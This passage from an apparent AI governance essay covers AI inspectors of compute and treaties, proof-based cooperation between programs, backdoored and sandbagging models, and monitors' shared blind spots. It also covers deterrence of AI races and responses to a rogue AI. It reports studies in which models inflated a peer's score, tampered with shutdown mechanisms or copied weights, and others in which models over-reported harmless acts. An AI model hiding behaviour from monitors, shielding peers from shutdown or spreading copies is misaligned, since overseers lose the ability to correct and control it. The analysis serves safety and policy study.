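A model can also be wrong. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check whether a thousand random networks were coloured so that no two connected points had the same colour. It recognised only 14% of the correct colourings, so as an inspector it would have accused most honest parties. It did better at writing a program to check the colouring. Current models are far stronger, but it still makes sense to have the AI read the untidy records and write an ordinary program for any part of the question that has an exact answer. People can then check the program.

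Scher and Thiergart note that an inspector can miss most violations and still catch a serious one if it takes many separate jobs. An inspector that recognises only 1% of forbidden jobs would have a 95% chance of catching a project that ran 300 of them, if its misses were independent. False alarms are more of a burden than missed violations. In Cankaya's example of a fleet that answers 17 billion requests a day, one false alarm per million requests would mean 17,000 a day. Reading only one request in a thousand would reduce that to 17, which people could investigate.

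Looser versions could start sooner where inspectors can already see the records. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could direct a company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search its files for possible violations. Outside agents are safer, because a company that planned to cheat could train its own to overlook the evidence. Under the AI Futures Project's *ai 2040 transparency plan*, any member of the public could have an AI search a research data centre's logs and write a short report. Developers would find it hard to hide anything because they could not predict what thousands of people would ask.

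### Programs that read each other

AIs that watch each other for their own protection have a different problem, because no employer tells them what to do with what they find. Suppose two AIs each choose between holding back and racing ahead. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In this prisoner's dilemma, each AI gains by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point each instead of 3.

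The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that the result can change if each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it chooses. One such program holds back if the other's code is identical to its own and races otherwise. If both players submit it, both hold back and get 3 points each. A player who switches to any other program faces an opponent that races, and so gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

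The program is very brittle. One extra space in the code breaks the match, so two developers who wrote the same policy in different words would race. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison with a search for a mathematical proof. Its program, FairBot, holds back if it finds a proof that the other program will hold back against it.

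When two FairBots meet, the reasoning looks circular, since each waits for proof about the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem breaks the circle. Let *P* be the statement "both hold back". If there is a proof of *P*, both programs will find it and hold back, which makes *P* true. It is therefore possible to prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true". According to Löb's theorem, any statement for which a formal system can prove this is itself provable in that system:

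if ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), then ⊢ *P*,

where ⊢ means "the system proves" and □*P* means "*P* is provable". So a proof of *P* exists, and both programs hold back. They can be written quite differently, as long as each follows this policy.

A stricter version, PrudentBot, holds back only if it can also prove that the other program would race against one that always races. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it races against any program that holds back unconditionally, so a group of PrudentBots would exploit an AI that never retaliated.

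*Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that intuition is a poor guide to these encounters. Two trusting programs, which hold back unless they can prove that the other will race, both race. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with racing in place of cooperation: a proof that both will race would make both race, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. Two suspicious programs, which race unless they can prove that the other will hold back, cooperate. These results hold even for programs with limited time to search for proofs, as long as the limit is high enough. A designer who made an AI trusting to prevent a race could therefore cause one, even if each AI could read the other's code.

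In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that could read each other's code. Some of the programs cooperated, while others used this access to deceive. Reading an opponent's code can therefore support an agreement, but it can also help one system exploit another.

### Why open weights are not open intentions

The mathematics assumes that one program can prove how another will behave by reading its code. But a neural network's code is short and mostly generic, and tells the computer to combine the input with the weights over and over. The model's behaviour depends on those weights, and nobody can yet use them to prove that it will hold back from a race. An AI that received a rival's weights could run the model and observe it in many situations, but it could still miss one in which the model would race.

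Someone can also hide a model's behaviour on purpose. Harack and colleagues describe a model that performs modestly until it receives a secret password, then shows abilities far beyond what the rules allow. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect this kind of backdoor in certain simple networks, even with the full weights and training data. The proof does not cover today's large models, but it means that access to the weights does not guarantee detection.

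Practical tests suggest the same. In July 2025 Anthropic reported on AI agents it had built to audit other models. One of them investigated a model that researchers had given a hidden goal. Working alone, the agent identified the goal in 13% of attempts, and this rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. Agents built on stronger models may do better, but the models they inspect will be stronger too. In December 2025 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, published the results of a contest that tested ten ways of detecting a model that deliberately underperforms. The auditors could not reliably tell such models from honest ones. In a separate report in December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the institute found that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

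Harack and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't rely on inspecting the weights. Inspectors could use the developer's training code to train small models on known data and measure how fast performance improves with size. If the declared model is much weaker than the trend predicts, that may be a sign of concealment. The training code is often the developer's most valuable secret, so a memoryless AI inspector might have to run the experiments.

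An AI may also show code or weights other than the ones it uses. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that a trusted chip can certify that a certain program produced a given output from a given input. Cryptographic proofs can confirm that a reply came from a particular model. Neither method shows whether a different version is running elsewhere, and the certificate stops being useful once the developer retrains the model. In Tennenholtz's game, nobody can change a program after the other side has read it. Real AIs could come close to this only if monitors controlled all the hardware those AIs might run on.

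### Many watchers with the same blind spot

Even imperfect inspectors could be effective in large numbers. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheat can get past one check 20% of the time and a second, independent check 5% of the time, so it gets past both only 1% of the time. If ten independent AIs each miss a runaway 20% of the time, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million.

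Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that people can keep AI systems independent enough to check one another. Drexler means systems that answer questions or perform bounded tasks, rather than agents with long-term plans of their own. To deceive people, a group of these systems would all have to support the same false answer, and any one of them could expose it. People could make such a conspiracy harder by using systems with different designs, training and information, assigning some to find faults in others' work, and restricting their communication. An AI that was pulling ahead would then have to fool or recruit every capable AI that inspected it.

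In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that general intelligence may first appear in a network of more limited AIs that trade skills and services. They propose controlled markets with audits, records of each agent's reputation and human oversight. Agents with a reputation to lose would have a reason to behave well and to avoid partners that did not. But in that case, the network itself could pull ahead. The AIs most capable of monitoring it would be members, and all members would benefit from its growth.

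The one-in-ten-million figure collapses if the watchers share a flaw. Suppose that a fraction *s* of attempts exploits a weakness common to all of them, and that each watcher independently misses a fraction *m* of the rest. The chance that *n* watchers all miss an attempt is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*^*n*.

Suppose 5% of attempts exploit a weakness that all the watchers share, and each watcher independently misses 20% of the rest. One watcher then misses 24% of attempts, two miss about 9%, three miss about 6% and ten still miss 5%. After the first few, money is better spent on making the watchers less alike than on adding more. A competent cheat would also search for the shared weakness, which would raise the 5%.

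Today's models share flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. An AI inspector may therefore be most lenient towards a project whose AI resembles it.

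Related models may also influence each other in ways that a reader would not notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. A copy of the original model, trained on those lists, named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect disappeared when the second model came from a different base model. The influence came through training rather than conversation, but it is a good reason not to let a model inspect related models or supply their training data.

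Models might also shield each other. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave seven models routine tasks that, if done properly, would lead to another AI being shut down. Without being told to protect it, some inflated the other model's score, tampered with the shutdown mechanism or tried to copy its weights to safety, and they did this more for a model they had cooperated with before. The situations were staged, and the models may have been imitating stories about loyal machines, but such imitation would still make them unreliable inspectors. The result is also evidence against assuming that AIs will treat each other as rivals, though it doesn't show that they would maintain an alliance when each had a lot to gain by defecting.

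AI inspectors can also report too much. When Anthropic tested models in 2025 with Petri, its automated auditing tool, some tried to report their fictional employers for harmless acts such as putting sugar in sweets. An inspector swayed more by a document's tone than by its facts would accuse honest developers, and a dishonest developer could fool it with cheerful reports. An AI that reported something as serious as a runaway would have to point to evidence that people or other kinds of instrument could check.

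Governments could try to build the duty to report into the AIs. Scher and Thiergart discuss an agreement under which every developer trains its models to refuse to help anyone break the agreement. If AIs do most of the research, a developer that wanted to race in secret would have to do much of the work without them. But a developer could train in a secret exception, or remove the refusal later with a little extra training. Rivals would have to repeat parts of the training to check that it was done as declared. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this could take from one to a hundred years to develop, and they mark the upper figure as uncertain.

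## Stopping a project that is racing ahead

If monitors find that a project is racing ahead, somebody has to slow or stop it while there is still time to respond. Governments could start by asking the developer what it is doing and escalate as far as bombing its data centres. Such measures work on a company or a state because it has buildings, suppliers and leaders who can give in. An AI acting on its own may depend only on the machines it runs on, so it calls for a different response.

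### Responses in order of force

The table runs from the mildest response to the most violent. The times are rough, and they assume that the preparations are complete.

| Response | Time to take effect | Reversible? | Needed beforehand | What survives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and inspection | Days to weeks | Yes | Agreed access and trained inspectors | Everything |
| Public exposure | Hours to publish, weeks or more to work | No | Evidence that others can check | Everything |
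| No new chips | Months | Yes | Control over suppliers | Existing chips, weights, algorithms |
| No cloud service | Hours | Yes | Records of who rents which chips, and authority to act | Chips the project owns, copies of the weights |
| Power cut at a monitored site | Minutes | Yes | A switch the developer cannot override | Weights, algorithms, other sites |
| Cyber sabotage | Hours to weeks | Partly | Months or years of work to get into the systems | Backups, algorithms, staff |
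| Physical attack | Hours | No | Weapons in range and a list of targets | Copies of the weights, algorithms, hidden sites |

Questioning the developer does no harm if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, but the project keeps running while the developer answers. Public exposure is also slow, since it works only if investors, staff, voters or other governments respond. It may also backfire, because every other developer would learn that a race is under way.

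Cutting off new chips takes longer still. If a developer normally doubles its stock of chips every year, ten weeks without deliveries leave it only about 12% short of what it would have had. Cloud companies could act much faster against OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, but Google and Meta have their own, and a government project probably would too.

Cutting the power stops training and inference almost immediately. If the alarm was false, this does little damage, because training software saves its state regularly and the developer loses only the work since the last save. Data centres usually have backup generators, so the switch has to cover those as well as the grid connection. The saved state of even a trillion-weight model fits on one large hard drive, so inspectors would also have to watch for anyone carrying a copy out of the building.

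Even destroying a data centre leaves copies of the weights elsewhere and staff who remember the algorithms. The developer needs new chips and a new building, but it doesn't have to repeat the research. Force therefore delays the project, and how much that helps depends on how long the delay lasts and what everyone does in the meantime.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will use force, or at least threaten to, when a rival gets close to superintelligence. The prospect of sabotage should then deter states from bidding for AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Unlike mutual assured destruction, MAIM threatens to disable a project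 before it succeeds rather than retaliate afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

MAIM is partly a prediction about how states will behave and partly a recommendation to make the standoff safer through talks about limits, agreed steps of escalation and verification. The prediction holds only if rivals can see a bid for dominance and disable it, their threat to do so is credible, and the leader yields.

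Delaney divides the argument slightly differently, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives MAIM about a 25% chance of working. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, but they illustrate how someone can find each step more likely than not and still expect MAIM to fail.

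### Seeing a bid for dominance

A deterrent needs a red line, an act that everyone knows will bring a response. The main red line that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose is fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AIs designs its successors without people. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most projections put months to years between that point and superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time to act.

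In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that others would notice a project racing ahead soon enough to stop it. Chips and data centres are easy to watch but reveal little about better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than its American competitors, and senior American officials said that it surprised them. Spies would also have to follow at least a dozen frontier laboratories in the United States alone, many with several sites. A spy who can see how far a rival has got can often steal its methods, so the rival cannot tell monitoring from theft.

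MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects to using fully automated research as the red line, because it is about the last point at which anyone could react and developers approach it gradually. A state could advance in steps so small that none of them seemed worth a war, a tactic known as salami slicing. The plan is also circular, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers, because outsiders can see both. That would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

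Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can deter too. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Although they have never said how destructive it would have to be, nobody has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't help a state decide whether its rival has crossed the line.

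The events of 2026 support the critics. METR had eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and people still dispute why the company's progress sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have had less evidence. Progress also sped up while humans were still doing much of the research, so a state waiting for the research to become fully autonomous would have had no reason to act.

### Disabling it

There is a strong case that rivals could disrupt a frontier project, at least for now. Hendrycks and Khoja note that such a project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have weak computer security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

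Disrupting a project is easier than stopping it. Developers track a training run closely, so they would probably notice interference and restore the last good copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. An AI developer that noticed such an attack could switch off the remaining machines before the worm reached them. In the war games MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides but never halted either, though the sample is small.

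Missiles would also struggle to reach every target. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit them all, because frontier training takes place at far fewer sites than AI work in general. But the number of training sites to hit will grow as developers learn to split training between them.

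Delaney suggests a subtler form of sabotage. China could plant malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so, and the United States might be afraid to use the model for military purposes. The claim would be hard to disprove because auditors still struggle to find hidden behaviour in a model.

A delay helps a close rival more than a country far behind. In the earlier example of a three-month lead, a six-month setback just as the leader begins to accelerate would put the rival three months ahead. The leader would probably see such an attack as a bid for dominance. Delaney therefore expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, and that China would have to accept limits too. A country with no advanced AI would gain less, because if it progresses at the ordinary pace, six months closes only a quarter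 of a 24-month gap. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country in this position, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

### Making the threat credible

A state that threatens sabotage has to convince the leading state that it would accept the consequences. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point to the American nuclear policy review of 2018, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Governments also see training an AI as ordinary business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage, and MAIM would require them to change both views. China's threats might be especially hard to believe because, as Delaney notes, it has issued many "final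 warnings" that were followed by little action.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such attitudes can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Spying on rivals and preparing cyberattacks is already routine work for intelligence agencies and military hackers. A state could also begin with small attacks and raise the stakes if the leader ignored them. Delaney lists what China might do, in order of severity:

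1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
2. covert sabotage, for example by paying criminals to cut cables
3. frequent assassinations of leading researchers
4. missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
5. tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
6. nuclear explosions at high altitude that destroy electronics across much of the country

The first is already normal between rival states, and the likelihood falls steeply from there.

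It may be unclear who carried out an attack near the top of this list. Wildeford and Delaney count this as a weakness compared with nuclear deterrence, and add that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't need attribution, because sabotage disrupts a project whoever is behind it. Sabotage can cause delay without attribution, but they also expect early attacks to warn the leader that it has crossed a line. The leader can't learn that from a failed training run if it suspects a software fault or blames the wrong country. An attacker that wants to send a warning therefore has to admit responsibility, at least in private, which gives up much of the safety of acting covertly.

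### Getting the leader to yield

A leader that believes the threat may still continue, because giving up the project would leave it about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. Mazarr and two colleagues made this objection in an earlier RAND commentary. The added penalty for trying and failing would be close to zero, so even a small chance of success would make it worthwhile to continue. MIRI concludes that attackers would have to threaten more than the AI project, which makes a wider war more likely. The leader might also speed up, since a country that reached superintelligence before the attack could, according to Mazarr, prevent it.

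Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even against a leader determined to continue. The leader would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research. If it also refused all inspection and negotiation, other states would have ample evidence of its intentions and could justify stronger measures. The two doubt that any government would continue whatever the consequences.

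Delaney offers a better reason to yield, that the saboteur might agree to slow down too. Suppose the leader values dominance at 100 and thinks it has a 40% chance of achieving it despite sabotage, so racing on is worth 40. It would race on if its only alternative were halting alone, worth nothing, but would stop for a joint slowdown worth 50. At a 60% chance of success, it would race on even if offered the joint slowdown. Domestic politics could also make a government reluctant to stop, since giving in to a threat looks weak, though it could say that it was slowing down for its own safety reasons.

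Mazarr would rather drop the threats altogether. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives anyone absolute dominance. The United States and China could then promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other's progress closely, and make their data centres and societies harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by two other RAND researchers (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also relies on resilience, which it compares to the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Well-protected data centres would make a surprise attack less tempting. But they would also be harder to stop if one project pulled far ahead, so the strategy depends on the forecast of gradual progress being right.

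### When the alarm may be false

When a monitored job does not match its record, the developer may be cheating, or a program or sensor may have failed. In an example from Arnold's article in AI Frontiers, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is preparing a nationwide cloud service. If the United States responded with sabotage, it could start a war over a mistake.

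How much an alarm means depends on how common cheating is. The rule is

odds after the alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate).

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the rival is racing in secret, and a check detects 95% of real cases but also raises an alarm in 5% of innocent ones. An alarm raises the odds from 1:99 to 19:99, so the probability that the rival is racing is still only 16%. If a second, independent check also raises an alarm, the probability rises to 78%, and a third alarm raises it to 99%. If the second check finds nothing wrong, the probability falls back to 1%. The checks have to be of different kinds, such as recomputing a job and measuring the power supply, because two checks that rely on the same faulty sensor would fail together.

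A frightened government might not wait for the second check. Let *P* be the probability that the runaway is real, *s* the chance that an attack would stop it, *L* the loss if nobody stops it, and *W* the expected cost of attacking, including the risk of war. Attacking looks worthwhile when

*P* × *s* × *L* > *W*.

If the government believes that *L* is ten times *W* and that the attack is certain to work, it will strike once *P* exceeds 10%. A single alarm would be enough, even though the rival is innocent in five out of six such cases. If the attack has only a 50% chance of working, the threshold rises to 20%, and the government waits after one alarm. Weak weapons make a mistaken attack less likely, but they also make the threat less convincing. Arnold writes in AI Frontiers that if each side expects the other to attack on suspicion, each has a reason to attack first.

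### Agreed steps after an alarm

Rivals can reduce this danger by deciding in advance what happens after a mismatch, with each step revealing more than the one before. For the monitored data centres described earlier, the procedure might look like this:

1. Within a day, the developer explains the mismatch and reruns the job in the sealed room.
2. Within three more days, it submits a larger random sample of jobs from the same machines, along with their power readings.
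3. Within another week, inspectors visit, watch the machines' memory being wiped and see the approved weights reloaded.
4. If the developer misses a deadline or the evidence still does not fit, the whole site loses power until both sides are satisfied.

The suspect machines would stay off from the first step onward, which costs little. A unit of 300 H100s is worth about $9 million at 2025 prices, so if the chips last four years, a week's pause wastes roughly $45,000 of their value. For a site with 100,000 H100s, it wastes about $15 million, plus the lost business. The first three steps take eleven days, which fits easily into a ten-week response window but would use up most of a two-week one.

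A fixed procedure also makes the reason for a refusal like Iraq's less important, because the power would go off whether the developer was hiding a training run or a military secret.

The side that does the checking could abuse the procedure by reporting false mismatches, either to see more of its rival's work or to keep the rival's machines idle. The parties might therefore limit the number of unexplained alarms each side can raise, or make the accuser pay for pauses that turn up nothing. The steps also work only at declared sites. If the evidence points to a hidden data centre, the accused government has to let inspectors in, and if it refuses, its rival has no way to switch the machines off.

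### Data centres within a rival's reach

An agreement might also collapse entirely. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* says this seems a bigger and more underrated risk than a secret project. Because Plan A lets the stock of chips keep growing, a country that left the deal could use a very large number of them to drive an intelligence explosion.

*AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The two countries place or build large new data centres where the other side can reach them. If the deal breaks down, each can disable or destroy the other's hardware before it is used to race ahead. A country that left the deal would therefore lose the chips that made leaving attractive. This is the opposite of Mazarr's advice to disperse and protect data centres, and it goes further than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who suggest building them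 in remote places where an attack would kill few people.

As a rough illustration, suppose today's 20 million H100-equivalents stay in protected places, and the other 180 million in Plan A's scenario go to exposed sites. If the deal collapses and both sides destroy what they can reach, the world loses 90% of its AI compute, and neither country has more than the whole world has today. The lost chips would have cost more than $5 trillion at 2025 prices, though they should be much cheaper by then. Both governments would have a strong reason to stay in the deal, but a mistake would hurt hospitals, businesses and everyone else who relies on AI.

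Hidden chips become more valuable in such a collapse. The secret project in Plan A's scenario would see its share of the world's compute rise from 0.25% to about 2.4%, and if the older chips were gone too, it might be the largest AI project in the world. A government with a big enough secret stock might therefore want the deal to fail. Exposed data centres help reinforce an accurate count of the chips, but the deal still needs that count.

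The destruction also has to be mutual. A country that struck first and defended its own sites would end up ahead, so each side needs a method of destruction that the other can't block. If the chips are on the rival's territory, the rival might seize them instead of destroying them. Chips that stop working without regular permission from both countries would help with both problems, but the controls would have to withstand a state that holds the hardware and has plenty of time to break them.

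*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes giving the means of deterrence to an international compute organisation and every participating country. One government's hesitation would then be less likely to let a runaway project go unanswered. But more parties could also act on a false alarm. If each of twenty countries had a 2% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 33%.

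### An AI spread across many machines

An AI acting on its own has no capital city to threaten and may not care about a treaty. If it runs on known machines, people can close its cloud accounts or cut the power, and they have little reason to hold back for fear of starting a war. The difficulty is reaching all the copies. If a fraction *f* of them survives and the number of copies doubles every *T* weeks, the AI is back to its old size after

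*T* × log₂(1/*f*) weeks.

An AI that doubles its number of copies every week can recover from losing 99% of them in less than seven weeks, and from losing 99.9% in ten. Responders therefore have to act almost everywhere at once, and then close the security holes and payment accounts through which the AI got its machines.

They also have to know who or what is behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* crisis exercises, participants played senior American officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was responsible, because the answer would shape the international response. A government that wrongly blamed a rival state could retaliate against a country whose help it needed to shut down the AI.

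*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers the worst case, in which an AI has spread around the world and threatens the survival of the American government or of humanity. It examines three measures with global reach that the United States might be able to start quickly and alone.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics. The pulse peaks at 50,000 volts per metre, which induces about 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire, possibly enough to ruin small components. But a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field tenfold, so a data centre might survive while the power grid outside failed. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take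 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers could mistake the launches for a first strike. People would also lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight whatever was left of the AI.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, and the study looks at three ways to attempt it. The first is to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that tell data where to go, but many of these operators are outside the United States. The second is to disable the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. This may be easier, because nine of the twelve organisations that run them have headquarters in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.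 The third is to disconnect cables and exchange points. The internet has more than 1,500 active exchange points and some 600 undersea cables, built or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through by other routes.

A shutdown of any kind would disrupt banking, emergency services and industrial control systems. It would contain the AI without removing it from the machines it already occupied, and people would have to coordinate the clean-up without the internet.

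The remaining measure is to attack the rogue AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Such a hunter could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only scattered stolen machines. But a hunter restricted enough for people to control may be too weak to win, and one without restrictions could become a second rogue AI. If the vermin had an off switch, the rogue AI might find it and use it.

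Vermeer considers these software tools more promising than the other two measures but highly speculative, and doubts that any of the three would work reliably. Countries that planned together before a crisis would have better options, such as simultaneous local and national shutdowns. For that, they would need an up-to-date list of data centres, someone at each one with the authority to cut the power, and a way to reach those people without the internet.

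## Keeping the other AIs close behind

Governments and companies could help trailing AI projects keep up, so that the leader's rivals are always strong enough to resist it and nobody has to stop it by force. This would mainly help contain a developer or state that uses AI to get ahead. It could also help against an AI acting on its own, because people would have other strong AIs to defend them. Either way, it works only if the others are not too far behind and a weaker AI can hold off a stronger one.

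### How far behind the others are

Analysts usually measure how far a follower trails in months, by checking how old the leading models were when the follower matched them. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and counts the months between a closed model first reaching each score and an open model (one with published weights) matching it. The US and British governments also run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, covers hacking. The best open models are Chinese, so the open-closed gap and the US-China gap are now largely the same.

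| Who trails the American frontier | Date of measurement | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Open models | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Open models, public benchmarks | 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | 4–6 months |
| Open models, private benchmarks | 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | 8–10 months |
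| DeepSeek V4 | May 2026 | CAISI | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CAISI | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | mid-2026 | AISI | 4–7 months |
| GLM-5.3, hacking | October 2026 | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | 6–7 months |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, even by accident, so private benchmarks are probably more accurate. Private benchmarks may still overstate the gap a little, because testers often run open models on other companies' servers, which sometimes makes the models perform worse.

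The definition of the gap matters too, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* In April 2026 Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, above the eight-month-old GPT-5 but below the five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro. It was about 8 points below the best closed model of that month. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Kimi K2.6 could therefore reasonably be described as five, seven or eight months behind.

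News reports often give a percentage instead. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gives 2.7%, from Stanford's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) takes its figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3% in October. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the tests behind them, because the gap can vary widely from test to test. On a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 93%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, they scored 21% and 57%.

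Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, shows the same contrast. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in July Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a test of web-page coding. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that in 41 attempts to exploit a flaw, the model never got as far as running its own code on the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

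### What the public gap leaves out

All these figures compare released models, but the strongest models haven't been released. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) suggests that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. If American labs take three months to release a finished model and Chinese labs release theirs immediately, a public gap of four months means a real gap of seven.

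The gap between publicly released models can shrink while the real gap between developers grows. If the leading developer stopped releasing models but kept improving them privately, its rivals would catch up with its last public model while falling further behind its internal ones. Public figures are still a good guide to what ordinary companies, defenders and criminals can use, but anyone using them to detect a runaway lead also needs the internal evidence that evaluators such as METR collect.

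How close the other AIs must stay depends on how fast the leader is moving. In the earlier example, a leader becomes unstoppable once it is 24 months of ordinary progress ahead. If the leader moves at twice the ordinary pace, roughly what METR measured at Anthropic, a follower eight months behind trails by 16 months of progress, which is tolerable. At three times the ordinary pace, the same follower trails by 24 months, the point at which the leader becomes unstoppable. At ten times, a follower would have to stay within about ten weeks of the leader, and no published measurement puts Chinese or open models that close.

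### Routes by which capability spreads

**Open weights** spread capability furthest, and nobody can take a published model back. But the best open models come from the followers, so they do little to help the second-place developer catch the leader. They mostly bring everyone else, including smaller countries and companies, to within a few months of the frontier, and they help the followers learn from each other. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. With so many, the failure of one hardly affects the balance.

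**Copying through outputs**, or distillation, means training a model on another model's answers. Its importance is disputed. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* cites an industry estimate that preventing it would add about seven months to the American lead, which the paper puts at eight months. Interconnects doubts that it is the main cause. Z.ai says it improved GLM-5.3 by giving it more varied practice tasks and more compute for practising them, and a competitor's answers can't supply the practice environments or the software to run them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. This is plausible, because a closed model that refuses to help with attacks gives a copier few examples to learn from. Nobody can copy a model's answers before its developer lets outsiders use it.

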